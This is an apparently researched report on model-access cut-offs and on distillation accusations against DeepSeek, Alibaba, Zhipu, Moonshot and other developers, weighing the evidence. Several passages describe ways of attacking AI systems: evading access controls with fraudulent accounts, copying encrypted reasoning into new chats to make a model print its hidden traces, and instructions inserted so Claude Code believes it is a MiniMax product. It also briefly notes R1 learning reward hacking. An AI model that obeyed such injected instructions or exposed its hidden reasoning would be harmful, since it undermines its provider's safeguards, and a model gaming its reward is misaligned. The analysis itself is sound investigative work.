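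Hours after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said that Anthropic would add computing capacity for Claude in Cursor, according to Shah and Kalia's *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Anthropic had refused to supply Windsurf because OpenAI might buy it, but it was now expanding supply to a tool owned by SpaceX, which also owned xAI. State of AI's *OpenAI Cut Cursor Off Over Musk* (2026), a trade commentary, suggests two explanations, that Cursor brought Anthropic a lot of revenue and that Anthropic depended on SpaceX for computing capacity. Brown gave no reason, so both are guesses, though plausible ones.

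OpenAI never carried out the full cut-off. It granted an extension at the November deadline, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed the tool Grok Build. The tool now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, which OpenAI had planned to withhold. According to *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026), the agreement strengthens protections on the use of OpenAI's models and their outputs. OpenAI credited "important technical progress" by the two companies but did not describe it, so outsiders can't judge whether SpaceX would now find it harder to train on OpenAI's outputs.

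### The four cases compared

| Customer | Stated reason | Use at issue | Training on outputs | Safety | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windsurf, June 2025 | Reported sale to OpenAI; scarce capacity | Reselling Claude in a code editor | Not alleged | Not mentioned | Direct access back after about six weeks |
| OpenAI, July 2025 | Breach of terms | Coding; comparison tests | Not alleged | Only as an exception for evaluation | Access promised for testing, scope unclear |
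| xAI, January 2026 | Policy towards major competitors, as Cursor reportedly put it | Coding through Cursor | Alleged five months later | Not mentioned in the reports | Engineers reportedly found other routes |
| Cursor, August 2026 | Distrust of its new owner, SpaceX | Reselling OpenAI's models in a code editor | Not alleged against Cursor; Musk admitted it of xAI | Mentioned, for Astra | New agreement in December |

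Anthropic made the first three decisions and OpenAI made the fourth. In all four, who the customer was, or who owned or was expected to own it, mattered more than anything the customer had provably done with the model. The best-supported claims of training on model outputs concern xAI, and most of the details about its use of Claude came out only after Anthropic had acted. Windsurf, which Anthropic accused of nothing, got less than five days' notice, while Cursor got 76 days, the longest its contract allowed.

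OpenAI was the only provider to give a safety reason for a cut-off. It said advancing capabilities brought "a new level of accountability" for how customers use Astra. Three weeks earlier it had said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in its safety framework. OpenAI did not mention the possibility that SpaceX might use Astra to speed up its own AI research. Anthropic did not publicly raise that possibility about Windsurf or OpenAI either, although Nulty complained about a competitor's engineers using Claude to write code.

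## The distillation accusations against DeepSeek

US companies accuse DeepSeek, an AI developer in Hangzhou owned by the investment firm High-Flyer, of covertly using their models and training its own on the outputs. Windsurf, OpenAI and Cursor bought access openly, so a provider could cut them off by ending a contract. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China and had no such contract with DeepSeek. The accusations have become much more detailed since January 2025, but outsiders still cannot see most of the evidence.

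### Microsoft and OpenAI, January 2025

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, and let anyone download the weights. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and competitive programming, at a reported training cost of about $6 million. US share prices fell sharply after the release.

OpenAI and its largest backer, Microsoft, soon claimed that DeepSeek had partly trained R1 on ChatGPT, according to FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank that favours a harder line on China. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* recounts that in 2024 Microsoft's security researchers noticed people they linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, said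 there was "substantial evidence" of distillation. None of them published logs, account records or sample prompts.

Heavy traffic from DeepSeek would not by itself prove distillation. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares the company's R1 model with GPT-4o, o1-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. DeepSeek's researchers also used GPT-4 Turbo, another OpenAI model, to judge answers on two of their tests. For the full version of o1, they relied on OpenAI's published scores because the API was hard to reach from mainland China. DeepSeek therefore had ordinary reasons to send OpenAI some requests, and Microsoft gave no figure showing whether the traffic far exceeded what this testing needed.

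### The House committee, April 2025

On 16 April 2025, the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) said it was "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation to create its model. The committee cited testimony from OpenAI, according to Claims Journal (2025). Leading US AI companies also told the committee they had "high confidence" in the accusation, according to the law firm Mintz (2025).

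OpenAI's testimony was more specific than its January claim. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), OpenAI testified that DeepSeek had bypassed protections on OpenAI's models to extract their reasoning, and had used that reasoning to develop R1 faster. The committee gave the accusation official standing, but its public case still relied on claims by DeepSeek's competitors. It also called the distillation unlawful, which went beyond what US courts had settled about training on another company's outputs.

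### DeepSeek's account of R1

DeepSeek gave its fullest public reply in September 2025, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper with the referees' correspondence. DeepSeek's researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. They acknowledged that R1's base model, like most others, had learned from web pages that included AI-generated text.

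DeepSeek built R1 on an earlier model, V3-Base. In the paper, DeepSeek says it trained V3-Base only on ordinary web pages and e-books. Some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3-Base may have indirectly picked up knowledge from those models. The researchers write that they "did not intentionally include" synthetic data from OpenAI in the final stage of that training.

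They then describe an experiment that needed no teacher model. They trained V3-Base with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. A program compared mathematical results with known solutions or ran the model's code against tests. The resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition. The finished R1 scored 79.8%.

This is DeepSeek's best evidence, because other developers can try the recipe. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face who refereed the paper, said other laboratories' attempts suggested the recipe was good enough without OpenAI's examples, but he couldn't be 100% sure DeepSeek hadn't used any. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, called the rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication".

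But R1-Zero wrote poorly and mixed languages, so DeepSeek trained R1, the model it released as its product, on about 800,000 further examples. Around 600,000 were reasoning examples, which DeepSeek says it made by sampling answers from its own partly trained model and keeping the correct ones. Another referee, Subbarao Kambhampati, told Science News that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand". That is a fair description of how openly it described its method, but it has not published its training data. The referees could judge whether the method could produce R1, but they could not confirm that DeepSeek had used nothing else.

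A team led by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences got several Chinese models to drop their trained-in descriptions of themselves, and DeepSeek-V3 responded that it was "created by OpenAI". The researchers had no American commercial interest in the outcome. The Jamestown Foundation, a US research institute, treats such results as proof of distillation, but the test cannot distinguish deliberate distillation from accidental exposure. A model trained on thousands of ChatGPT answers from public websites might give the same response, and DeepSeek acknowledges that V3-Base was trained on many such answers.

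### OpenAI's letter, February 2026

On 12 February 2026 OpenAI wrote to the House committee again. According to a Reuters report carried by The News, OpenAI said it had seen "accounts associated with DeepSeek employees" finding ways around its access restrictions, including third-party routers that hid where requests came from. It also said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from US models automatically for distillation.

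OpenAI now attributed the conduct to DeepSeek's employees, whereas Microsoft had earlier observed people who seemed to be connected with the company. According to Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI had been raising the matter privately since shortly after R1's release and believed DeepSeek was now using the outputs to train R1's successor. The evidence came from an internal OpenAI review, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*.

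John Moolenaar, the committee's Republican chair, responded that Chinese companies had "ripped off OpenAI to build DeepSeek". That claim goes further than the new evidence, because employees who were evading OpenAI's restrictions a year after R1's release may not have done so while building R1. DeepSeek and High-Flyer did not immediately answer Reuters' questions.

### What the 150,000 exchanges were for

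Anthropic put a number on DeepSeek's activity 11 days later. It reported that DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. DeepSeek accounted for over 150,000 of them:

150,000 ÷ 16,000,000 ≈ 0.9%

DeepSeek, the best-known of the three companies, therefore accounted for only about 1% of the reported traffic. Anthropic listed three purposes for DeepSeek's exchanges but did not say how many served each.

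In some exchanges, DeepSeek had Claude reconstruct the steps behind finished answers to produce reasoning data. A reconstruction may differ from the reasoning trace Claude wrote at the time, but a student model can still learn from it, just as a pupil can learn from a worked solution written after the answer was known.

DeepSeek also had Claude serve as a reward model by grading answers against rubrics, which are lists of criteria such as "states the main risk" or "answers in one paragraph". A reward model is a model that supplies the scores for reinforcement learning. Developers need one for tasks such as writing a letter or giving advice, where no program can check the answer against a known solution. DeepSeek's method for R1 shows how the scores enter training. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and the program computes for each

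advantage = (score − the group's average score) ÷ the group's standard deviation

Suppose four answers score 2, 4, 6 and 8. The average is 5 and the standard deviation about 2.24, so the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Training makes the last two answers more likely and the first two less likely.

For R1, DeepSeek says it built its own reward model. It showed DeepSeek-V3 two answers to the same question, asked four times which was better, and kept only the pairs with a clear winner. It then trained a scoring model on 66,000 such pairs. But with long training R1 learned to earn high scores without giving better answers, a problem called reward hacking, so DeepSeek used these scores for only the last 400 training steps. A stronger grader would presumably be harder to exploit, which would give DeepSeek a good reason to want to use Claude for grading.

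The third purpose was political. DeepSeek asked Claude to write "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarian rule. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek probably wanted to use these alternatives to train its models to steer conversations away from topics that China censors. This would help DeepSeek operate under Chinese law, but would do little to improve its models' capabilities or speed up its research.

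The 150,000 exchanges could still have been a useful amount of data, even at 1% of Anthropic's total. If each had graded one answer, they would have covered about 290 steps of R1's training, which scored 512 answers per step. If each had instead produced a reasoning example, they would have equalled a quarter of the roughly 600,000 that DeepSeek used for R1. These comparisons show only that the amount of data was large enough to matter.

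### Over 12 million exchanges in 14 days

In September 2026, Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek over 12.1 million exchanges that took place over 14 days in July, or about 860,000 a day. At that rate, DeepSeek would have matched the February total roughly every four hours.

The eightyfold difference between the counts does not measure growth in distillation, because Anthropic did not say how long DeepSeek took to generate the earlier 150,000 exchanges, and the activity had also changed. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek was now covertly reselling Claude as its own model to some customers, selecting users of coding tools such as Claude Code and OpenCode. These tools may send dozens of requests for one programming job, which would raise the count quickly.

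Anthropic says DeepSeek also collected the exchanges for training and obtained some of Claude's hidden reasoning. That reasoning would be more valuable than the reconstructions from the earlier campaign, because it records the steps Claude wrote while working on the problem. But Anthropic did not say how many of the 12.1 million exchanges produced reasoning traces and how many mainly served customers.

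If the account is correct, DeepSeek judged Claude better than its own models for at least some coding work. The covert reselling could also have misled people measuring DeepSeek's progress, because someone who tested a DeepSeek model through one of the affected tools might have been testing Claude without knowing it. Where DeepSeek has published a model's weights, testers can avoid this by running the model on their own computers.

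The evidence against DeepSeek concerns training data, grading and covert reselling. Anthropic's two reports do not accuse DeepSeek of having Claude write its training software or run its experiments, though Anthropic does accuse other Chinese developers of similar uses.

### The $5.6 million training cost

The distillation claims mattered more because DeepSeek's low costs seemed to show that a company with few chips could catch up through clever engineering. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a cost of $5.6 million for V3, the model underlying R1. DeepSeek later published a separate figure for R1. Both figures are based on an assumed rental price of $2 an hour for each Nvidia H800 chip.

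| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| V3: main training on text | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extending the length of text it can handle | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: later training on examples and feedback | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating R1's training examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

In September 2026, three US security agencies called the $5.6 million figure "misleading" because it left out the true cost of data DeepSeek had acquired through distillation, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The agencies said DeepSeek had run an organised campaign since late 2024 and had used the results in both V3 and R1.

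DeepSeek never presented $5.6 million as its total spending. It wrote in its technical report that the figure covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and experiments "on architectures, algorithms, or data". The figure also leaves out salaries and the up-front cost of buying thousands of chips. People who took it as the full cost of building a model like V3 were wrong, whether or not DeepSeek distilled anything.

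The distilled data might have cost DeepSeek very little. R1's 800,000 training examples averaged about 5,400 tokens, the short chunks of text that providers use for billing. Suppose DeepSeek had bought every one of them from a US provider at $15 per million tokens:

800,000 × 5,400 × $15 ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ $65,000

That is just over 1% of $5.6 million, and grey-market resellers charge less than the official price, so the agencies' objection barely changes the estimate of what DeepSeek spent. But a company without a rival's model to learn from might have to spend much more to reach the same level, because it would have to create equally good data some other way. The agencies did not estimate how much more. SecureWorld points out that they relied on DeepSeek's own report and offered no independent accounting.

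SecureWorld lists the models that the agencies say DeepSeek targeted, including Claude 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4. All of these came out after R1, so DeepSeek cannot have used them to train the original V3 or R1. Only some of the GPT-4 variants on the list were available in time. The other models could have contributed to later versions, such as the updated R1 released in mid-2025. But the $5.6 million figure dates from December 2024, so later distillation has no bearing on it.

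### How far outsiders can check

Anthropic says it attributed the campaigns with "high confidence" from IP addresses, request metadata, and signs of shared infrastructure. DeepSeek's accounts sent similar requests at coordinated times and shared payment methods, and Anthropic says it traced the accounts to specific researchers. In some of the February cases, unnamed industry partners had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

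These are reasonable grounds for an attribution, but outsiders cannot repeat the analysis. Anthropic has not published the logs, which contain other people's data and might help evaders avoid detection. Resellers make attribution harder because they mix traffic from several customers. Anthropic found that some accounts used by Alibaba had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so the number it assigns to each company depends on how well it separated their traffic. An independent auditor could test the attributions by examining the logs under a confidentiality agreement.

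DeepSeek's customers could also check part of the July account by comparing Anthropic's records with their own. Anthropic says the relayed requests included a Chinese technology company's plans for its main AI programme and login details for a Russian government database, so the organisations concerned have obvious reasons not to comment publicly.

OpenAI and Anthropic have an interest in being believed, because they lose business if cheaper models catch up. Anthropic also presents distillation as a reason to keep US restrictions on chip exports to China. Still, the two companies compete with each other and have described similar conduct, and Anthropic gave details that DeepSeek could rebut but has not publicly rebutted. DeepSeek was among the six companies that did not respond to requests for comment on the US agencies' claims, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names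 six Chinese AI firms*. DeepSeek's denial to *Nature*'s referees concerned the reasoning examples used for R1 and came before Anthropic's accusations about Claude.

People at DeepSeek probably used Claude and OpenAI's models on a large scale in ways the providers had forbidden. The evidence that DeepSeek trained on the outputs is weaker, because providers can't see what happens to an answer after they send it. Anthropic infers the training from the form of the requests. That inference is fairly strong for rubric grading and for requests to reconstruct reasoning, which have few other uses at that volume. It is weaker for ordinary programming requests that DeepSeek relayed for customers, since DeepSeek could have passed on the answers without keeping them.

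The logs are even less informative about how much DeepSeek benefited. Just Security, which argues for sanctions against the company, accepts that outsiders cannot easily measure the gain, which would depend on the skill copied and how well DeepSeek fitted the data into its training. R1-Zero's results suggest that DeepSeek could have achieved much of R1's mathematical ability without a teacher model. No comparable public experiment exists for the coding skills that it allegedly took from Claude in 2026. The most direct test would be to train the same model with and without Claude's outputs, which only DeepSeek can do.

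## Chinese developers accused of using Claude for model development, 2026

Anthropic's accusations against Alibaba, Zhipu and SenseTime come closer to AI research automation than its accusations against DeepSeek. Anthropic says in its September 2026 report that the three companies also had Claude do some of the work of building their models, such as writing training software, inventing practice tasks and monitoring training runs. These are the closest public examples of customers using a rival's model to automate their own AI research. But Anthropic describes each case in only a few sentences and has not published the companies' requests to Claude.

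### Alibaba's infrastructure, environments and architecture research

Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud-computing company, develops the Qwen models. Anthropic says that people affiliated with Alibaba ran the largest distillation campaign it has measured, against Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Each request included the same instruction, which made Claude write out its reasoning between text markers before answering. Alibaba's software saved the reasoning and turned it into training examples for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. At the peak, more than 3,500 accounts generated nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or roughly 850 per account.

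Anthropic then adds, in three sentences, that Alibaba also used Claude for its own research and development. It names three kinds of work.

Infrastructure for model development is the software that lets researchers use thousands of chips at once. It splits a large model across the chips, feeds them data, and saves the weights regularly so that a crash doesn't destroy a week's work. This counts as AI research because it affects how many experiments a team can run. If crashes and delays leave a company's chips idle 20% of the time, and Claude helps an engineer halve that, the chips do useful work 90% of the time instead of 80%. The team can then run an eighth more experiments on the same chips.

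A reinforcement learning environment consists of a practice task, the tools a model needs to attempt it, and a way to score the attempt. One might contain a copy of a shop's website with a broken checkout page, a command line for editing the code, and ten hidden tests that pass only if the checkout works. Someone has to plant the fault, confirm that it can be fixed, and write tests that a model can't pass by cheating. A developer's choice of tasks shapes what its model becomes good at. Anthropic had said in February that some distillers wanted Claude to generate tens of thousands of tasks rather than answers to copy. Alibaba could keep using an environment on each new version of Qwen long after Anthropic had closed the account used to help make it.

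Architecture research looks for better ways to arrange the calculations inside a model. For example, many models compare each word in a text with every word before it, which takes about 5 billion comparisons for a text of 100,000 words. A researcher might try comparing each word with only the previous 1,000, which takes about 100 million, and then train a small model with each method to see how much the shortcut reduces quality. Claude could suggest the change, write the code or work out why the model with the shortcut did worse. Of the three kinds of work, this is the closest to what people fear from AI research automation, because a better architecture can improve every later model that uses it.

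Anthropic says Claude helped develop the infrastructure and environments and advance the architecture research, which leaves Claude's contribution very unclear. This description could fit an engineer who occasionally pasted in an error message, or a group of Claude agents that ran experiments all night. Nothing Anthropic has published shows that Claude did a large share of Alibaba's research.

In one respect, providers can get better evidence of research help than of distillation. If an engineer at Alibaba asks Claude for help with a training script, Anthropic can tell from the request what the help is for, provided it knows who sent it. The accusation therefore depends heavily on whether Anthropic has matched the accounts to the right company. Anthropic still can't see whether Alibaba used what Claude wrote.

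### Two overlapping counts of Alibaba's traffic

Anthropic has given two totals for the exchanges with Claude that it attributes to Alibaba. The first was in a letter dated 10 June to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Republican and Democrat on the US Senate Banking Committee. In it, Anthropic counted more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts, according to *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. In September, Anthropic counted over 151 million exchanges between May and July.

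Both periods include 1 May to 5 June, so adding the totals to get 180 million would count many exchanges twice. If the exchanges described in the letter occurred at an even rate, about 6 million of them took place in April and 23 million in the shared 36 days. The combined total would then be about 157 million.

On the same assumption, Alibaba's traffic rose from about 640,000 exchanges a day before 6 June to about 2.3 million afterwards. The campaign may have grown that fast, but Anthropic may also have identified more of Alibaba's accounts after sending the letter. Its September report describes two main pools of accounts, with nearly 5,000 in the first, but gives no size for the second, so outsiders can't match the pools to the 25,000 accounts in the letter.

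### Zhipu's use of Claude in post-training

Zhipu, known outside China as Z.ai, makes the GLM models. Anthropic says Zhipu used Claude to improve its post-training, the training that turns a text predictor into a model that follows instructions and solves problems. According to Anthropic, Zhipu rotated through 273 fraudulent accounts over ten days to collect reasoning traces from Claude Opus 4.8, and also sent captured traces back through Claude to tidy them into a consistent form for training.

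Zhipu also had Claude judge models' outputs, score and filter training data, write tasks, supply solutions and implement tests. In a hypothetical example of how these jobs fit together, Claude writes a task asking for a program to sort dates, along with a correct solution and tests that catch common mistakes. Zhipu's model attempts the task 50 times, and five attempts pass. Claude scores those five for clarity, and Zhipu trains its model on the best two.

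This work includes deciding which tasks are worth learning from and what a good answer looks like, and researchers at AI developers spend a lot of their time on those decisions. To the extent that Zhipu let Claude make them, it automated part of its research, though much of the work is repetitive and one could reasonably call it data production rather than research.

Anthropic gives a rough breakdown of Zhipu's traffic, but not of Alibaba's. It attributes over 3 million exchanges to Zhipu during ten days in June and says that most of them were used to clean distilled outputs, which would leave less than half for writing tasks, judging answers and other uses. However, it also counted 770,609 exchanges passing through Zhipu's cleaning system in the same ten days, about a quarter of 3 million, and does not explain the difference. Anthropic attributes more than 3.4 million exchanges to Zhipu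 over 17 days in June and July.

Before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu also used two US companies' models to train for cyberattacks. Its researchers turned public data on software vulnerabilities into capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. They had another US developer's best model solve the challenges. After giving up on Anthropic's better-protected Fable model, they used Claude Opus 4.6, mainly to grade the solutions. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that by the end of September, Anthropic was warning that GLM-5.3 rivalled its Mythos model at hacking. Anthropic has not shown how much of that ability came from the campaign.

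### Engineering work at SenseTime and MiniMax

SenseTime, a Chinese company best known for image recognition, bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, according to Anthropic. The sellers had obtained them from apps and routing services that logged their users' exchanges. SenseTime then had Claude write the distillation pipeline, the series of programs that uses such records to train a student model. A pipeline typically removes duplicates and failed answers, puts the remaining records into a standard format and passes them to the training program.

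Anthropic says SenseTime also used Claude to launch and monitor training runs. Launching a run involves choosing settings, such as how much each example should change the weights, then reserving chips and starting the job. Monitoring involves checking that the student model's errors keep falling. If they suddenly increase, someone has to decide whether to wait, remove a faulty batch of data or restart from an earlier copy of the weights, and a bad decision can waste days of computing time.

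To do this work, Claude would need at least the records of each run, and probably permission to execute commands on SenseTime's computers. SenseTime may therefore have given Claude a more active role in its research process than the others did. But Anthropic does not give dates, the number of exchanges or the name of the model SenseTime was training. It also does not say whether Claude made decisions about the runs or only alerted an engineer.

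The US government makes a similar accusation against MiniMax. The NSA, CISA and FBI say in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) that MiniMax used Claude Code for internal software development, including generating, analysing and refining code. They say it also inserted instructions meant to convince Claude Code that it was a MiniMax product. This accusation resembles Anthropic's 2025 complaint about OpenAI's engineers and has the same weakness. The agencies don't say whether the software trained models or did something more ordinary, such as managing customers' accounts.

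### Campaigns by Moonshot, MiniMax and Xiaomi

Anthropic's accusations against Moonshot, MiniMax and Xiaomi mostly concern training data. The table gives the figures from its February and September reports.

| Developer | Period | Exchanges | Main activity, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | Before 23 February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Collecting examples of coding, tool use, data analysis and computer control |
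| Moonshot AI | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million | Passing customers' requests to Claude, saving answers and extracting reasoning traces |
| MiniMax | Before 23 February 2026 | Over 13 million | Collecting examples of coding and tool use |
| MiniMax | No dates in the September report | No count | Running a disguised reselling service, apparently to harvest its users' exchanges |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 | Replaying its own users' sessions through Claude to make training data |

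Besides having Claude answer questions, the phone maker Xiaomi had it reconstruct the software environments in which Xiaomi's users had been working, invent both sides of conversations between a programmer and a model, and judge the quality of answers. Xiaomi wanted the results for reinforcement learning as well as imitation, so some of this work resembles Alibaba's.

Anthropic caught MiniMax's earlier campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. MiniMax had evidently built a system that could easily switch from one teacher model to another. A rival with such a system can start benefiting from a provider's new release almost immediately.

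In Moonshot's case, the US agencies and Anthropic emphasise different models. The agencies say Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic says the campaigns it has found since February targeted its Opus models, and that most of the requests Moonshot relayed went to Opus. The agencies and Anthropic may have looked at different traffic. The agencies also list gpt-oss-20b among the models Moonshot distilled. OpenAI lets anyone download that model's weights, so its inclusion does not show that Moonshot evaded any restrictions.

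### OpenAI's accusation against Moonshot

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI accused people working for Moonshot of extracting hidden reasoning traces from its models. OpenAI says in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* that the operators did not break its encryption. They copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another and asked the model to write it out as plain text, according to Johnson (2026), *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*. Anthropic had described Moonshot and DeepSeek using much the same method on Claude.

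OpenAI first noticed the activity at the beginning of July. On 24 and 25 July it saw 16,000 prompts that fitted the pattern, from 4,000 users. By 28 July, when OpenAI says it had fully disrupted the operation, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000. OpenAI attributes only a "core cluster" of the activity to Moonshot and is unsure whether the rest is related. Johnson notes that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for the attribution and declined to provide more information "for security reasons".

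The 16,000 prompts are few compared with the 23 million exchanges Anthropic attributes to Moonshot, but OpenAI counted only one kind of prompt over two days. OpenAI's account makes Anthropic's description of Moonshot's method more credible, although the two companies share information about distillation and OpenAI published second. OpenAI does not accuse Moonshot of using its models for research or engineering, so the claims about Alibaba's, Zhipu's and SenseTime's research work still depend on Anthropic's account.

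### Replies from the companies and from China

The accused companies have said very little. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters in June. It had also not responded to the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, by the time the newspaper published Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026). Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu did not respond to requests for comment on the US agencies' advisory. Moonshot had not replied to CyberScoop when the outlet reported on Kimi K3 in July, and Johnson's article on OpenAI's accusation contains no reply from Moonshot.

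The Chinese government has responded more forcefully. On 9 September its Commerce Ministry called the US agencies' claims groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that developers use worldwide, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). After Anthropic published its September report, the Foreign Ministry said it firmly opposed distorting facts to smear China (Now Finance, *【AI大戰】Anthropic:阿里「蒸餾」攻擊最猛烈 月之暗面借Claude「過橋」*). Calling distillation a common practice does not address the claims about fraudulent accounts or about using Claude to write training software.

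Tian Feng, who used to run a research institute at SenseTime, told the Global Times in June that the accusations were an attempt to "kick away the ladder" from competitors, and that Chinese companies had advanced through lawful data and better algorithms. Chen and Zhang also point out that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors who accused it of training on their books without permission. The settlement makes Anthropic's complaint awkward, but it has no bearing on what Alibaba did.

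An Bo, an AI professor at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, disputes the agencies' claim that distillation is the core of the Chinese companies' model development, according to 冯 (2026), in *中方反驳美“AI蒸馏”指责，商务部：美方指控于事无凭，于法无据*. An says the public evidence shows companies matching US models with fewer chips, less precise arithmetic and cleverer architectures, whether or not they also used US models' outputs. His objection is fair, because the agencies published no measurements to support the word "core". But if Alibaba used Claude for architecture research, it may be hard to separate its own innovations from Claude's help.

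Huxiu's *中国大模型创始人在政治上很愚蠢* (2026), a commentary that is also very critical of Chinese AI founders, objects to Anthropic's term "distillation attack". It argues that Anthropic uses the term for three different complaints: breach of contract, fake accounts and the secret forwarding of users' data. Anthropic also discusses Alibaba's architecture research in a section on distillation and describes its total for Alibaba, 151 million exchanges, as the "scale of distillation attacks", so readers can't tell whether that total includes the research requests.

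### The missing figures on research work

Anthropic does not say how much of Alibaba's traffic was research work and how much was data collection. If a typical research job, such as finding a fault in a training program, takes 50 exchanges, and 1% of the 151 million exchanges were research work, then Alibaba gave Claude about 330 such jobs a day from May to July, enough to help a large research department. If the share were 0.01%, it gave Claude about three a day, which might be the work of one engineer.

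Anthropic could probably estimate the share itself. It has already attributed the accounts to Alibaba, and it could sort a random sample of their requests into research work, data collection and other uses. Publishing the percentages would not expose anyone's private data or reveal much about how Anthropic detects distillation.

Nobody has published a figure for the research time saved either. The US agencies say the companies they accuse see "significantly shorter" development timelines, but don't say how much shorter or how they know. They also attribute the saving to distillation rather than help with research. Anthropic can tell from its logs that Claude repaired a training script, but not how long an Alibaba engineer would have taken without it.

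Alibaba has its own coding models, which it can use without fake accounts, so the time Claude saves is better measured against those models than against a human engineer. If Claude fixes a fault in 30 minutes and Qwen would have taken 40, Alibaba saves only ten minutes by using Claude, even if a person would have needed a whole day.

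## Experiments and estimates on how much access speeds up a rival

Researchers have measured the benefits of access in two ways. Some have trained student models on a stronger model's outputs and tested how much the students improved. Others have given AI agents research tasks and compared their work with people's. A thousand well-chosen examples can greatly improve a weak student, and agents can now do much of the engineering in AI research. It is less clear how far either result applies to a large developer that already has strong models.

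### Imitating ChatGPT in 2023

An early test of distillation from a commercial model gave disappointing results. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained several small models, including two versions of Meta's LLaMA, on tens of thousands of ChatGPT answers that people had posted online. About 70 paid raters then compared the small models' answers with ChatGPT's, without knowing which model had written which. They judged about 70% of the small models' answers to be at least as good.

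But the student models scored no better than the models they were built from on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem-solving, and training them on more of ChatGPT's answers did not help. They had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style, and raters without expert knowledge missed the mistakes. One student model explained a machine-learning algorithm in much the same layout as ChatGPT but got the content completely wrong.

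Distillation worked much better when Gudibande and colleagues targeted a single skill. They had ChatGPT write about 6,000 questions and answers on facts from Wikipedia, and a student model trained on these came close to ChatGPT's accuracy on similar questions. They concluded that developers of open models would gain more from building better base models than from copying more answers.

### Learning from reasoning traces

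By 2025 developers had much better base models, and Google offered a model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, that showed its reasoning traces. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) had it answer 59,029 questions, many of them mathematical. They kept 1,000 hard questions on varied topics and trained one of Alibaba's Qwen models on Gemini's traces and answers. Training took 26 minutes on 16 chips.

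Before training, the Qwen model solved 8 of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME mathematics competition. After training it solved 15, and it reached 17 when the researchers added the word "Wait" each time it was about to stop, which made it keep working. Gemini solved 18. A later analysis, *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025), found that models can show the same link between longer reasoning and better scores without any distillation. The gain from adding "Wait" is therefore weak evidence of what the Qwen model learned from Gemini, but the earlier gain of seven problems came from the 1,000 training examples alone.

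The choice of examples mattered more than the number. Training on 1,000 random examples gave much worse results than training on the selected 1,000, and using all 59,000 gave little improvement. Only about 54% of the selected answers were correct, which suggests that the student model mainly learned how to work through a hard problem. The number of exchanges in a distillation campaign is therefore a poor measure of how much the rival gained.

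DeepSeek ran a larger experiment with its own model as the teacher. *DeepSeek-R1* describes six students, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion weights, that DeepSeek trained on 800,000 examples generated with R1. The table compares one of them with three other models built on the 32-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5.

| Model | Training | AIME 2024 | Teacher's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Alibaba's standard training | 26.7% | No teacher |
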